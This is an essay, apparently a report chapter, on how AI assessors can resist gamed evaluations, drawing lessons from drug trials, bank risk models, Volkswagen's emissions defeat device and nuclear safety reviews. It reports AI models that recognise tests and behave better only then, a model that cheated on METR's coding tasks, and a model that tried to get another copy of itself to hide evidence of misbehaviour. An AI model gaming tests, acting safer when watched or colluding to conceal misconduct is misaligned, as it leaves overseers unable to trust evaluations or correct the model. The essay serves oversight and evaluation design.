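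*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how deterrence can fail. A trial costs $10 million, passes 80% of effective drugs and passes 5% of worthless ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a worthless drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run one, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average. With twenty worthless drugs for every effective one, the same test would then produce a pool of approved drugs in which 56% are worthless.

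Tetenov's 15% is an average, and some drugs earn far more than that average, so the figure doesn't by itself show that the FDA is far too strict. Bates and colleagues applied the same reasoning to simplified versions of the FDA's standards, with a total trial cost of $50 million. The table shows how large the profit has to be before testing a worthless drug pays.

| What the company must achieve | Chance that a worthless drug passes | Profit above which a $50 million bluff pays |
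|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| Success in one trial, at a stricter standard | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| Success in one trial, at the usual standard | 2.5% | $2 billion |
| Success in at least one of two trials | 4.94% | About $1 billion |

The last standard is looser than the FDA's normal practice, but it has a precedent. The agency approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without.

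A stricter standard also rejects more drugs that work. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), the regulator chooses a threshold that balances wrongful approvals against wrongful rejections, and the company considers that threshold when deciding whether to apply. Bates and colleagues find that, for a drug with a small market, the usual standard can be stricter than deterrence requires.

In February 2026 the FDA made one trial its default requirement instead of two. Prasad and Makary accept that a second trial cuts the chance of passing an inert substance from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. They argue that this mattered more when companies knew little about how their drugs worked. Today the agency can also look at a drug's mechanism and its effects on the body, and it can examine one trial more carefully than two. Former FDA officials interviewed for *Experts react to FDA's shift to single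 pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

Prasad and Makary are right that two badly designed trials can be worse than one good one. But on the table's figures, the change to one trial means that a bluff pays once the profit reaches $2 billion, down from $80 billion, unless the supporting evidence is hard to fake. One trial may also cost less than two, which would make bluffing even more attractive.

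The FDA draft, published four months later, is more cautious. It warns that the usual standard may allow too many false passes when there was little reason to expect the drug to work. Suppose that one candidate drug in ten works, and that trials pass 80% of the drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't. About 22% of the drugs that pass will be ineffective. If only one in a hundred works, that share rises to about three-quarters. An AI assessor needs a similar estimate, made before the test, of how likely a model is to be safe, and she will often have little to base it on.

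Deterrence, like the bond in the earlier example, also fails when a developer wrongly believes its model is safe. The assessor therefore has to consider both how much harm a false pass would do and whether a dishonest developer would find the test worth taking.

### Tests that cost almost nothing to repeat

The high cost of drug trials protects regulators by discouraging companies from testing drugs they don't believe in and by limiting how often they can try again. At a false-pass rate of 5%, a company that runs twenty trials of ineffective drugs has a 64% chance of passing at least one, but at $50 million per trial, it would have to spend $1 billion.

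Many AI tests have no such protection. A test that needs human volunteers or laboratory work can be expensive, but a developer can run an automated one overnight. If each attempt costs $10,000, twenty attempts cost $200,000, which is trivial compared with a release worth $1 billion. Under Tetenov's rule, the assessor would need a false-pass rate below 0.001% to deter a dishonest developer.

Suppose a model misbehaves in one run out of twenty, and passes a test if it completes 60 runs without misbehaving. It has about a 5% chance of passing. The developer repeats the test twenty times, gets one clean set of 60 runs and sends only that set to the assessor. The report is accurate, and the assessor has no reason to doubt it. But if she had seen all 1,200 runs, she would have found about 60 cases of misbehaviour.

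If the assessor knows that the developer made twenty attempts, she can correct for them by allowing each a false-pass rate of 0.25% instead of 5%, which keeps the overall rate at about 5%. If the developer hides its failed attempts, she can't tell how strict the test should have been.

A developer can also tilt a single test by checking the results as they come in and stopping when they look good. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, describe tests that account for this. They treat the evidence as winnings from a bet that the product works. If the product is worthless, the bet is fair, so the firm can't make money on average, no matter when it stops.

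Suppose a drug trial compares patients in pairs, one on the drug and one on a placebo. The company's score starts at 1. It rises by half when the patient on the drug does better and falls by half when that patient does worse. A worthless drug wins half the pairs, so its average score stays at 1, and the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If a drug wins three pairs in four, its score will usually reach 20 within a few dozen pairs. The regulator can therefore approve any drug whose score reaches 20 and let the company stop the trial when it likes.

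This protection disappears if the company can abandon a bad run and start again from 1 without paying again. The required score also depends on the entry fee. In the method of Chugg and colleagues, the average reward for a worthless product can't exceed that fee. If a company pays $10,000 for a chance at $1 billion, its score would have to reach 100,000. The assessor could accept a lower score if she discouraged repeated attempts, perhaps by charging a large fee for each one or making the company wait three months after a failure.

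Chugg and colleagues also mention related work that applies such tests to AI services. Users can keep checking whether a provider has secretly replaced its model with a worse one, without false alarms piling up as they do. HP's printers posed a similar problem when they accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a software update. An assessor who approves a model needs a way to tell whether it is still the model she tested.

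### Training a model to pass

A developer can train a model on the questions in a test, whereas a pill can't learn from its trial. A model trained this way may answer those questions correctly and still behave badly when a user asks something slightly different. Similarly, a teacher can't use the mark of a pupil who has seen the exam paper to judge what he knows about the rest of the course.

A developer can tilt a test without putting its questions into the training data. Suppose it trains twenty versions of a model, tests them all and releases the one with the best score. Some of that version's advantage is real and some is luck, and the developer has selected for both. If it then uses the results to guide the next round of training, it will gradually fit the model to the test. This can happen without anyone intending it, because engineers who want a safer model will naturally keep the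 changes that improve its safety score.

Training against a test can also hide the behaviour the test is supposed to detect, as it did in the OpenAI experiment on reasoning traces. An assessor who used those traces as her test would have thought the model had improved.

The usual defence is to keep a set of test questions secret from the developer. This works best the first time. Each score the assessor reports gives the developer a little information, and after enough attempts it can improve its score on questions it has never read. The assessor can slow this down by reporting only a pass or fail and by replacing the questions regularly. She also has to know whether the developer keeps a copy of the questions she sends to its model, since the test may run on the developer's own computers.

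### Banks that measured their own risk

Bank regulators have tried letting the better-informed party do the measuring. Under international rules known as Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, banks could use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. The regulator had to approve each model first. As with trading risk, a lower estimate let the bank hold less capital.

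*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, compares German loans regulated under the banks' own models with loans still under the older, simpler rules. The models underestimated the default rate by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the models defaulted more often than the others, even though banks held less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk.

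Matthew Plosser and João Santos, economists at the New York Fed, studied loans that several banks had made jointly. Each bank had to report its own estimate of the chance that the borrower would default. Banks with less capital tended to report lower estimates than their partners did.

The Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, has also asked banks to rate the same borrowers. In 2013 it found that differences in their ratings could move a bank's capital ratio from 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%, though most banks were closer together. Honest modellers can disagree, so this spread isn't proof of manipulation. Plosser and Santos have stronger evidence because the banks in their study tended to report lower estimates when they had more need of them.

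The German case is a warning for anyone who plans to approve an AI developer's testing method and then let the developer apply it. The German regulator examined the banks' models before approving them, and an AI assessor may have less expertise than that regulator had.

### Should the regulator publish its test?

In its annual stress tests, the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. The banks supply data on their loans and investments, and the results help determine how much capital each bank must hold. The Fed long withheld the full details of its models so that banks couldn't work out exactly how to improve their results.

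Banks complained that they had to hold billions of dollars because of models they couldn't examine, and their trade groups sued the Fed in December 2024. In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the models and inviting comments on them and on the imaginary recessions. Supporters argued that this was fairer and that outsiders would find mistakes. Michael Barr opposed the proposal because he feared that banks would rearrange their investments to suit the models without becoming safer, and that the Fed would find it harder to keep the models up to date.

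An earlier American stress test gives some support to Barr's second fear. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large mortgage companies, published its model in full and left it largely unchanged for years. Both companies were passing the test shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. The test also assumed too mild a fall in house prices, so publishing the model was only part of the problem.

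The banks have a reasonable complaint, and AI developers would have the same one about a secret test that could block a release. A mistake in the test could do them serious harm, and they couldn't find it. But AI developers can adapt to a published test much faster than a bank can rearrange its loans. A sensible compromise would be to publish the dangers the test covers, the scoring method and some sample questions, but keep the actual questions secret. An independent reviewer could check the secret part for errors, and a developer that failed could appeal to the reviewer.

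### Five questions to ask about an AI test

Stein and colleagues want governments to take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests. They would let private evaluators, under public oversight, run tests that need only a model's answers. An assessor also has to consider secrecy and repetition, because developers can easily train against a test and run it again.

| Question | What the assessor should want | Does current practice meet it? |
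|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test? | Someone the developer doesn't control, who sets the pass mark before seeing any results | Partly. Outside evaluators write some tests, but developers also rely on their own |
| Who holds it back? | The assessor keeps the questions secret and replaces them regularly | Partly. Evaluators can keep questions private, but running them on a developer's computers may reveal them |
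| Who runs it? | The assessor, on the version that the developer will use or release | Sometimes. OpenAI's pilots allow some outside testing for a few weeks or months |
| Who sees the failed runs? | The assessor, from a complete record | Rarely. California and New York ask for summaries; Transluce is due to see many of OpenAI's earlier transcripts |
| How many attempts count? | All of them, with a stricter pass mark for each attempt as the number grows | Mostly not. Developers have no common rule for counting or reporting attempts |

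Counting attempts is probably the easiest of these to improve. A developer's computers can record every run automatically, and an embedded evaluator could compare that record with what the developer reported. A false count would also be easier to prove in court than a misleading judgement about risk.

Deciding what counts as an attempt is harder. If a model fails, the developer should fix it and test it again, and a rule that punished this would discourage safety work. But the developer could also make a trivial change and call the result a new model. An assessor could let developers practise as often as they like on their own tests and count only attempts at the assessor's secret test. After each failure, the developer would have to explain what it had changed and why, and then answer new questions.

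## Testing a subject that can tell it is being tested

Anyone who tests a drug or a reactor part assumes that it would behave the same way if nobody were testing it. An engineer who opens a safety valve 300 times without a failure can be about 95% confident that it sticks less than once in a hundred times, because a worse valve would probably have stuck at least once. But this inference holds only if the valve is as likely to stick in the plant as on the test bench. If the valve could detect the bench and worked properly only there, 300 clean openings would be no evidence of how it behaves in the plant.

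Drugs often perform worse in ordinary use than in trials, since ordinary patients may be older, sicker and more likely to forget their pills. A regulator can allow for this by asking for a trial in older patients, but she has no similar correction for a product that changes its behaviour because it is being tested.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American regulators used to approve new cars based on laboratory tests. The car stood on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still, and was driven through a published schedule of speeds. The main city schedule lasted 31 minutes and covered 11 miles. Publishing the schedule made the test fair and repeatable, but it also let manufacturers know exactly what a test looked like.

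Volkswagen admitted how it used this knowledge in a statement of facts agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice. In 2006 its supervisors realised that they couldn't build a diesel engine that met the new American limit on nitrogen oxides and still attracted enough buyers. They had engineers write software that recognised the published test schedules. The car met the limit during tests and turned down its emissions controls the rest of the time, when it sometimes emitted 35 times the limit. Some engineers objected, but that November a supervisor told them to carry on and, in substance, not to get caught. Although the law already required Volkswagen to describe and justify any device that altered the emissions controls, its staff did not disclose this software.

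In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out from the cars' software how it recognised a test. The software tracked the car's distance and travel time and compared them with the profiles of known tests, up to seven in later versions. The car stayed in its low-emission mode as long as the journey fitted at least one profile. Once the journey had departed from all of them, the software ruled out a test and switched out of that mode. It therefore treated any doubtful journey as a test. Mistaking an ordinary journey for a test meant a few minutes of cleaner driving, while missing a real test could have exposed Volkswagen's fraud.

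Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired them for a project that cost about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the engineers fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. They also drove one nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State.

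Two of the three cars tested on the road were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). One emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. On the California regulator's dynamometer, the same two cars had emitted about half the limit or less. Cold engines couldn't explain the difference, because the road tests started with warm engines. The third car otherwise met the limit but exceeded it about tenfold on the hilly route, so a high reading on the road did not prove cheating.

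The California regulator investigated, and Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults. In December 2014, during the investigation, a new version of the software appeared for the Passat. Contag and colleagues found that it also checked the steering wheel, which stays still on a dynamometer because nobody has to steer. The road measurements alone were not enough to make Volkswagen confess. It did so in September 2015, after regulators made it clear that they wouldn't approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

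The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of affected cars in the United States at about 590,000. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil claims.

Regulators changed their tests as well. A week after formally accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all manufacturers that it would add tests for "defeat devices", the legal term for such software, and it declined to say what the tests would be. In Europe, a working group was already preparing road tests before the scandal broke (ICCT, 2014). The EU made these tests part of the approval of new models in 2017.

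General Motors did this before Volkswagen. In the early 1990s it sold Cadillacs that polluted more when the air conditioning was on, and regulators tested them with it off. Contag and colleagues also found a timer in the Fiat 500X that cut back one of the pollution controls 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. Official tests are short, so a car can pass many of them by keeping its emissions low for half an hour.

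### When nobody wrote the switch

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that made cars behave differently during emissions tests. They left emails, some of them objected, and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. An AI system may acquire similar behaviour in training without anyone at the developer intending it, in which case nobody there could confess to designing it. Developers reward models for passing automatically graded tasks, and a model that gets better at predicting what the grader checks will often score higher.

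The evidence that models recognise tests comes partly from what they write. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that awareness of being tested had risen from 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in some experimental models trained by reward. It also described models searching for information about how they would be graded. In September 2025, Anthropic published a system card, an account of how a developer tested a model, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It reported that the model had remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated tests. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show a precise trend. They probably also understate recognition, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

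Researchers can also ask a model directly whether it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have ranked them correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges and 50% for guessing. Developers have since released much more capable models, so people may no longer be better at this.

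Recognising a test does no harm if the system would have behaved the same way anyway. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* reproduces an example in which Claude 3.7 correctly recognised a test and then decided against misbehaving. One example can't show whether recognition caused the decision, but researchers have also run experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested. Hobbhahn says covert misbehaviour rose when researchers removed signs of awareness and fell when they added them. Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to suspicion of a test. The model then sometimes behaved markedly worse, though on average no worse than Anthropic's previous models.

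These experiments are good evidence that some of the good behaviour seen in tests depends on the model recognising that it is being tested. How much is less clear, because suppressing an internal pattern may disturb other things the model does. Hobbhahn also runs Apollo Research, which has an interest in the finding because it argues for giving testers more access. O'Brien goes further in *Evaluation Awareness*, reporting that some models adjust their answers to look safer or less capable than they are.

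### Three scores for one model

METR (2026) ran into a related problem that June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks for this, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or breaking the rules of the task. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

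| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

None of these methods is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although an assessor worried about hacking might consider finding the loophole the more important skill. Excluding those attempts removed all the data from several of the longest tasks. The top of the resulting range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

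METR didn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, based on the long-term trend in AI and on test scores from OpenAI, so the independent test relied partly on the developer's disclosure. METR also said that OpenAI had the right to review and approve its post, and warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR saw signs that the model sometimes cheated openly and sometimes recognised a test and behaved well. The model reasoned about the evaluation, and OpenAI reported incidents in which it had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that people had caught this, since it suggested they would also catch something worse. But METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid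 detection. METR is right to worry, because a model that had learned to hide its misbehaviour would get the same clean result as one that had improved. METR added that no ordinary test before release could tell them apart.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose that one AI system in ten is unsafe, and that a test passes every safe system and catches 90% of the unsafe ones that don't recognise it. If none of them recognise it, 900 safe systems and 10 unsafe ones will pass out of every 1,000 tested, so a system that has passed has a 1.1% chance of being unsafe. Recognition can raise that chance, because unsafe systems that recognise the test may behave well enough to pass.

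Now suppose that half of the 100 unsafe systems recognise the test and behave well during it. Those 50 all pass, and so do five of the other 50. A system that passes now has a 5.8% chance of being unsafe.

| Unsafe systems that recognise the test and behave | Unsafe systems that pass | All systems that pass | Chance that a system that passed is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |
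| Half | 55 | 955 | 5.8% |
| 90% | 91 | 991 | 9.2% |
| No test at all | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

If 90% of unsafe systems recognise the test and behave safely during it, a pass is only weak evidence that a system is safe. A failure still shows that a system is unsafe, since only unsafe systems fail in this example.

When half of the unsafe systems recognise the test, making it more sensitive hardly helps. Even if it catches all the others, the chance that a system that passes is unsafe falls only from 5.8% to 5.3%. Repeating the original test cannot bring the chance below 5.3% either. Reducing recognition from half to a quarter, without otherwise improving the test, would cut it to 3.5%. An assessor with money to spend on better tests should therefore usually spend it on making them harder to recognise.

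To use this table, an assessor needs the share of unsafe systems that would recognise the test and behave better because of it, which nobody has measured. She can't use the published rates of awareness instead, because a figure such as 13% is the share of transcripts in which one model mentioned a test. She can still work out how high the unmeasured share would have to be to change her decision, and then ask whether she can rule out a share that high.

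### Surprise inspections

The usual way to stop a firm from preparing for an inspection is to give no notice. Nuclear inspectors do this, and it would work on an AI developer too. An assessor who arrives unannounced and takes a copy of the model in service makes it much harder for the developer to substitute a better-behaved version.

For an AI system, the equivalent of an unannounced visit is a test task mixed in with ordinary work, in the same format and with the same tools. A language model usually starts each session with no memory of the last one, so it has to recognise a test from the task in front of it rather than from the inspector's schedule. The developer has to let the assessor insert such tasks, and must also keep any mention of them out of files and messages that its agents can read.

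A system that can't distinguish tests from other tasks can guarantee a pass only by behaving well on all of them. Volkswagen's software shows how useful this could be, because it kept emissions low on any drive that might have been a test. If the official test had looked like an ordinary commute, the cars would have had to keep emissions low on those commutes too.

Making a test look like real use is hardest for the behaviour that matters most. An assessor can mix a routine coding task in with a system's real work, but she can't give a live system a real opportunity to attack a hospital. She has to simulate the hospital, and a system that knows more than she does about hospital networks may notice her mistakes.

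### Measurement in real use

Measuring cars on the road worked where laboratory tests had failed because regulators cared about how cars behaved on the road. An AI assessor can likewise compare how a system behaves in tests with how it behaves at work. She needs similar tasks in both settings and records of what the system did, such as the files it changed, the commands it ran and the computers it contacted. If a system breaks its instructions in one test out of 1,000 but in one real task out of 50, something about the test is probably changing its behaviour, even if nobody knows what.

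An assessor should decide in advance how big a gap she will accept between a system's behavior in tests and in use. At the time of the West Virginia study, the United States had no standard for emissions from ordinary cars in use. Carder said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that this made an absolute comparison between the road and the laboratory impossible. The ICCT later set out a seven-step method for detecting suspicious emissions controls by testing the vehicle, without reading its code. Its *VW defeat devices* describes a trial on two Mercedes cars. AI assessors have no agreed equivalent.

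The main drawback is that the system must already be in use. Volkswagen sold the affected cars for more than six years before it confessed. Pollution builds up gradually, so regulators who acted late could still prevent a lot of it. But a single action by an AI system could do serious damage before anyone looked at the records. A developer can reduce this risk by starting with a few users and limited permissions, although a system that behaves well under tight limits may not do so once those limits are lifted.

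Measurement also depends on someone recognising the harm. A sensor in an exhaust pipe detects nitrogen oxides however clever the car's engineers were, but an assessor reading code written by a capable AI system may miss a flaw the system deliberately inserted. The system may also be able to change the records. In October 2026 METR argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as critical security systems, because AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

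### Undisclosed tests

Keeping a test secret stops a developer from tuning its model to the questions, but it doesn't stop the model from detecting that it is being tested. Volkswagen's software compared each journey with known emissions tests, and a secret schedule of speeds would have defeated that comparison. But the software also checked the steering wheel, which stays still in a laboratory whatever schedule the driver follows.

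An AI assessor has to disguise the setting as well as hide the questions. Test scenarios often look artificial because their writers keep them short and clear, with one obvious temptation. Building them from records of real work, including the irrelevant emails and half-finished files, should make them more convincing. The assessor needs the developer's help to get those records and has to protect the privacy of the people in them.

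She can check whether her tests are distinguishable from real records by mixing the two and asking a model to sort them, as Needham and colleagues did. If the model sorts them well, the tests need more work. Poor sorting is less conclusive, because a system trying to pass the tests would have a reason to sort them badly. A more capable system may also detect clues that she and a weaker model miss.

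### Examining the mechanism

An assessor can look for the switch instead of trying to fool it. Contag and colleagues searched 926 versions of car software and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them. Their method was at least a hundred times faster than putting cars on a dynamometer. One of them, Kirill Levchenko, said in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*, "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore."

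The researchers knew what kind of device they were looking for, and technical documents traded by car enthusiasts explained how the software worked. But the test detector had a harmless-sounding name, the "acoustic condition". Their automatic search looked for code that compared a journey with known tests, so it wasn't designed to find Fiat's timer, which they found by hand.

An AI model has no line of code that switches its behaviour during tests. An assessor has to look for patterns of activity inside the model that appear in tests but not in real use, then suppress them and see whether its behaviour changes, as Anthropic did. This requires access to the model itself, not just its answers. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need such access because a deceptive system that recognises tests could appear harmless in them. The assessor also needs the model's reasoning traces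 and an account of whether the developer trained the model to make those traces look better.

This method can show that a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, but it can't yet show that a model doesn't. Researchers understand only part of what happens inside these models, and suppressing one pattern may leave others that have the same effect. As systems become more capable, assessors may be able to follow less of their reasoning, even with complete access.

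Outside reviewers could also examine how a model was trained. Apollo Research suggests that they look at the developer's sensitive records and publish only their conclusion. It accepts that developers will always know more about their own training runs, but argues that specialists who work with several companies could become better at detecting deception. Apollo would like to do this work itself, so it isn't a neutral judge. Still, developers save earlier versions of a model as they train it, and an assessor could use these to compare how the model behaved before and after it learned to recognise tests, which isn't possible by testing only the finished model.

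## Giving someone the job of attacking the case

By the time a developer wants to release a system, its staff have usually written an argument that the system is safe. They want the release to go ahead, so they tend to notice evidence for the argument and overlook evidence against it. An assessor who knows less than they do may struggle to find the gaps, but she can have someone else attack the argument and then judge the dispute. Banks, nuclear operators and drug regulators all use some form of adversarial review.

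### Who attacks, and what they need

American regulators expect banks to have their risk models attacked by someone who didn't build them, a practice the regulators call effective challenge. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, describes this as critical analysis by experts with enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

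The 2011 definition included incentives, competence and influence. The new definition replaces incentives with independence. An independent reviewer has no reason to approve a bad model, but she may also have no incentive to look hard for its flaws.

The new guidance is also weaker than it looks, because supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it and it excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information about these systems. An opinion article in American Banker accepts that the old framework didn't fit language models but criticises regulators for removing it without a replacement. For now, an AI assessor can borrow the definition, but bank regulators haven't explained how to apply it to a language model.

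JPMorgan Chase's experience in 2012 shows why reviewers need enough standing to resist pressure. The bank's investment office wanted a new risk model because the old one showed that the office had exceeded its risk limit. The bank's own inquiry later found that the new model's reviewers had felt pressure to approve it quickly. One of the model's spreadsheets divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risks look smaller. The office lost about $6 billion that year.

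In Britain, nuclear operators arrange for engineers who did not write a safety case to attack it, usually before the regulator decides on it. The industry calls this independent nuclear safety assessment. The engineers may work for the operator. But under *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023), guidance for inspectors at ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, challengers should not manage the activity, have a stake in it or have helped to develop the idea. They should be able to take a concern to the top of the organisation and, if necessary, advise managers to stop work. Each operator must also have a nuclear safety committee, which can't meet without at least one independent member.

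The people who write the case can make it easier to attack. Under ONR's *Safety cases*, they should identify its weaknesses and uncertainties and explain how they will deal with any unresolved safety issues. They should also disclose where they used AI to write or analyse it.

A reviewer who is independent on paper may still fail to scrutinize a safety case. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe, and that the independent adviser had endorsed their work without reading it properly.

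The FDA's advisory committees consist of outside experts, mostly doctors and statisticians. They hear the company and the agency's staff at a public meeting, question both and vote. The agency doesn't have to follow the vote. A study of meetings from 2010 to 2021 by Joshua Daval's group at Harvard found that the agency granted approval after 97% of favourable votes but refused it after only 67% of unfavourable ones.

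In American nuclear licensing, a member of the public can attack the case for a licence. Anyone whose interests the licence could affect may ask for a hearing, but must raise a specific objection and support it with facts or expert opinion. A panel, usually one lawyer and two technical experts, then hears both sides.

| Form of review | Who attacks | What they need most | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
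| Effective challenge | Experts who did not build the bank's model | Standing to force a change | The bank's senior managers |
| Independent nuclear safety assessment | Engineers who did not write the case | A candid case and a route to the board | The operator, though the regulator can still withhold permission |
| FDA advisory committee | Outside doctors and statisticians | The full evidence and the right question | The FDA |
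| Contested nuclear hearing | Members of the public, local groups or states | Documents, witnesses and money for experts | The hearing panel, subject to appeal |

### The hearings on emergency core cooling

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel overheats. In the early 1970s nobody had tested such a system at full scale. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, relied on computer calculations.

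In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, steam blew much of the emergency water out through the break before it could reach the simulated core. The commission responded with interim standards in June 1971, including a 2,300°F limit on the temperature of the metal tubes that hold the fuel. Environmental groups attacked these standards in one licensing case after another, so in January 1972 the commission opened a single national hearing to settle the matter.

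About 60 groups joined together as challengers. Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Daniel Ford, a young economist, did most of their technical work. Both were from the Union of Concerned Scientists. Neither had designed a reactor, but they had read the technical reports, and their side had a lawyer who could cross-examine the government's witnesses.

The most damaging testimony came from the commission's own experts. Scientists at the government laboratories that did its safety research said under questioning that they doubted the calculations. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge National Laboratory named colleagues who shared his doubts. Internal documents also showed that two of the commission's senior reviewers, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had advised against the interim standards in 1971 because too little was known, and that their superiors had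 adopted the standards anyway.

The hearing took 125 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. In December 1973 the commission lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F, capped how far the tubes could corrode and required more cautious assumptions in the calculations. The challengers thought the new rules were still too lenient.

Larger tests from the late 1970s suggested that the cooling systems worked better than these cautious estimates predicted, and in 1988 regulators allowed more realistic calculations. The challengers had probably overestimated the danger, but they were right that the commission didn't know enough to be so confident.

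Kendall and Ford closed part of an expertise gap by finding people who already had doubts and making them answer questions in public. They did this without becoming greater experts than the regulator, but they needed internal documents and the right to question witnesses the commission would not have chosen. A challenger at an AI company would need to question its safety researchers on similar terms, which the evaluators now inside OpenAI can't do.

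### Aducanumab

A committee can also find the flaw in a case and still be overruled. In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped both large trials of aducanumab, the Alzheimer's drug later sold as Aduhelm, because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. In a later analysis with more data, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial still showed no benefit, but Biogen applied for approval.

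The FDA and Biogen took the unusual step of preparing a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. The head of the FDA's neuroscience office strongly favoured the drug, but the agency's own statistician argued in the same set of papers that the evidence was not good enough. In November 2020 the committee voted on whether the successful trial, on its own, was strong evidence that the drug worked. One member voted yes, eight no, and two were uncertain. The committee also voted on whether it was reasonable, given everything else, to treat that trial as the main evidence. No members voted yes, ten voted no, and one was uncertain.

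The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on a different basis, accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it improves a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Aducanumab clearly removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. But the committee had not voted on whether removing amyloid was a good enough reason to approve the drug.

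Three members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, called the drug's approval probably the worst approval decision in recent US history. Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year and later halved the price. European regulators refused the drug, and in 2022 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, said it would pay only for patients in approved trials. Congressional investigators that year criticised the FDA for working unusually closely with Biogen. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

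The FDA's decision could be defended, since patients with a fatal disease had few options and two later drugs that remove amyloid modestly slowed decline in their trials. But the agency could only get round the committee's answer by changing the question. An AI assessor who appoints challengers can prevent this by giving them the exact claim the decision will depend on and going back to them if that claim changes.

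The vote probably still mattered because the committee met in public, so insurers and doctors could see why its members objected. A developer that receives a similar objection in private can ignore it with far fewer consequences.

### Pressure to license reactors faster

Contested review takes time, and governments that want more nuclear power have been trying to limit such review. A May 2025 executive order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to streamline its public hearings. It also directed the commission to cut its committee of outside reactor experts to the minimum the law requires. In Britain, a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton reported in November 2025 that slow and overcautious regulation had helped make the country one of the most expensive places in the world to build a reactor.

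Reformers argue that delay itself harms safety, because fossil-fuel plants keep running and polluting in the meantime. They also object to procedures that add little, such as the hearing that American law has long required on a new reactor's construction permit even when nobody opposes it.

The AI Now Institute objects in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that governments are using the AI industry's demand for electricity to justify weaker nuclear safety rules. It also criticises plans to have generative AI draft licensing documents. Engineers often discover hazards while working out how to justify a design, so a fluent document that nobody had to think through could leave those hazards undiscovered.

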